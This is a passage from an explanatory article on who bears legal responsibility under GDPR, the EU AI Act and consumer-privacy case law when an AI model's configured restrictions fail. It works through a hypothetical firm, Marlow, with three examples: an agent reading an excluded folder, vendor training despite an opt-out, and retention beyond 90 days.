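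The controller must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees and be able to show that its use of the data complies with the law. The processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions. Both must secure the data, which includes, where appropriate, regularly testing whether their safeguards are effective. A European company can therefore have a duty to test an AI restriction that protects personal data, even if no regulator has applied the reasoning in the Todd Snyder case to it.

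In this scheme, settings are instructions. Some vendors' contracts define the customer's instructions as the customer's configuration of the product plus the product's documentation. Under such a contract, the vendor has not followed instructions if there is an enforcement failure. This doesn't apply to a documented coverage gap, because the customer has agreed to the documentation that describes it.

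A processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use. If Marlow's transcripts contained the names of its customers' buyers, the vendor would probably have become a controller by training a model on the transcripts despite the opt-out. It would then need its own legal basis for the training and could not defend itself by arguing that Marlow was responsible.

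In December 2023, in a case about a Lithuanian Covid-19 app, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that regulators can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf. The court made exceptions for processing that serves the processor's own purposes and for processing that the controller can't reasonably be taken to have agreed to. Training on data despite an explicit opt-out seems to fit both exceptions.

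Compensation works differently from fines, because a person who suffers harm can claim the full amount from either company if both were involved in the processing and each bears some responsibility. The company that pays can then recover the other's share. To escape liability, a company must prove that it was not responsible in any way for the event that caused the harm. A dated record of seeded tests would be useful evidence for a controller trying to prove this.

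GDPR covers only personal data. It would not protect the prices in Marlow's bids, however confidential they were.

### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses different roles. A provider develops an AI system or has one developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses one in its professional activities. Most of a deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, evaluate workers or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary coding agent or office assistant is usually not high-risk. But a company that repurposed a general assistant to rank job applicants could make it high-risk, and could take on a provider's duties as well.

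A deployer of a high-risk system has to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign trained people to oversee the system;
- monitor how it operates, stop using it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them;
- inform workers before using the system in their workplace.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. Until then, a European company's duty to check an AI restriction comes mainly from its contracts and GDPR.

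Once the duties apply, the deployer would be responsible for some gaps. An organization that ignores a limit stated in the instructions would have trouble blaming the provider. The logging duty is less demanding, because a deployer need not keep records it never receives. The provider has to build logging into a high-risk system, so responsibility would fall first on the provider if the product recorded too little.

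### Can customers be expected to check what they can't inspect?

Vendors control the software, the servers and the training data. On one view, it is unfair to hold a customer responsible for a control it can't inspect. Marlow's administrator, for example, had little chance of detecting that the vendor had trained on her agent's transcripts.

The reply is that customers can test behavior without seeing the code, as Todd Snyder could see that its banner had disappeared. Seeded tests could have exposed both the Copilot email fault and the agent's access to Marlow's Pricing folder. When customers can't observe whether a vendor is keeping a promise, they can negotiate for evidence, including contractual audit rights.

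Each argument is right about different failures, so a customer's duty to check a control should depend on what the customer could realistically have found. The duty is strongest for settings the customer configures and for behavior that a simple test would reveal, and weakest for what a vendor does with data inside its own systems.

Another reason to put the first duty on the vendor when a fault is the same for everyone is that it avoids duplicate testing. Suppose 10,000 organizations each need 60 questions to test a restriction across an assistant's surfaces and mail folders. Together they would ask 600,000 questions to find a fault that the vendor could have found with 60. The calculation changes for faults that depend on one tenant's combination of settings. The vendor may never have tested that combination, so the customer's own test could find a fault that the vendor's tests missed.

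Small customers also have less power to negotiate for evidence. A regulator could consider this when deciding what check would have been reasonable, though it was not the deciding factor in the cases against Everalbum, Google, Todd Snyder or Healthline.

### From consumer cases to workplace AI

Of those four cases, only *Rodriguez* went to trial. The other three settled. Settlements show what a regulator was willing to allege and what a company was willing to accept, but they don't bind a court in a later dispute.

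In Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*, the privacy advocate Alan Butler calls the verdict "an anchoring point" that could affect negotiations in other privacy cases. The article also gives two reasons for caution: Google settled a case about Chrome's Incognito mode without paying users, and a judge refused to let a case about Chrome's sync setting proceed as a class action.

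Baker Botts advises businesses to regularly audit and test all their consumer-facing privacy tools. It is reasonable to extend this advice to the restrictions on an AI assistant, especially one that handles consumers' data, but no decision has required businesses to test them.

A court might also expect more of an administrator than of the ordinary phone user in *Rodriguez*, because configuring software is part of her job and her employer has a contract with the vendor. The table shows how a dispute over Marlow's three gaps might go.

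| What happened | Marlow's best argument | The vendor's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copied the Pricing folder | The console showed the exclusion as on | The agent's help page stated the limit |
| The vendor trained on the agent's transcripts | The vendor had promised not to | The contract limits what it owes |
| The vendor kept file summaries past day 90 | The console still showed "90 days" | It had updated the help page |

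Marlow's case is clearest on training, because the vendor broke an explicit promise. The vendor could not easily defend itself as Microsoft did after the email fault, by saying that nobody saw anything they weren't authorized to see. Google similarly argued that its data was de-identified, and Seeborg rejected that argument because Google had told users it would not collect the data at all.

The other two disputes could depend on where the vendor disclosed the limit. Seeborg accepted Google's new wording partly because it was plain, and Google had put it at the top of the page with the controls. Marlow's vendor had disclosed its limits only on help pages. A court could find that misleading, but it could also expect a professional to have read those pages.

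Even if Marlow won a claim against the vendor, it might recover little, because business software contracts often cap the vendor's liability, commonly at the fees for the previous 12 months. If Marlow pays $30 a month for each of its 300 employees, that cap would be $108,000. If the leaked price list had cost it a $2 million order, Marlow could recover at most about 5 percent of the loss, unless it had negotiated a higher cap for breaches of confidentiality.
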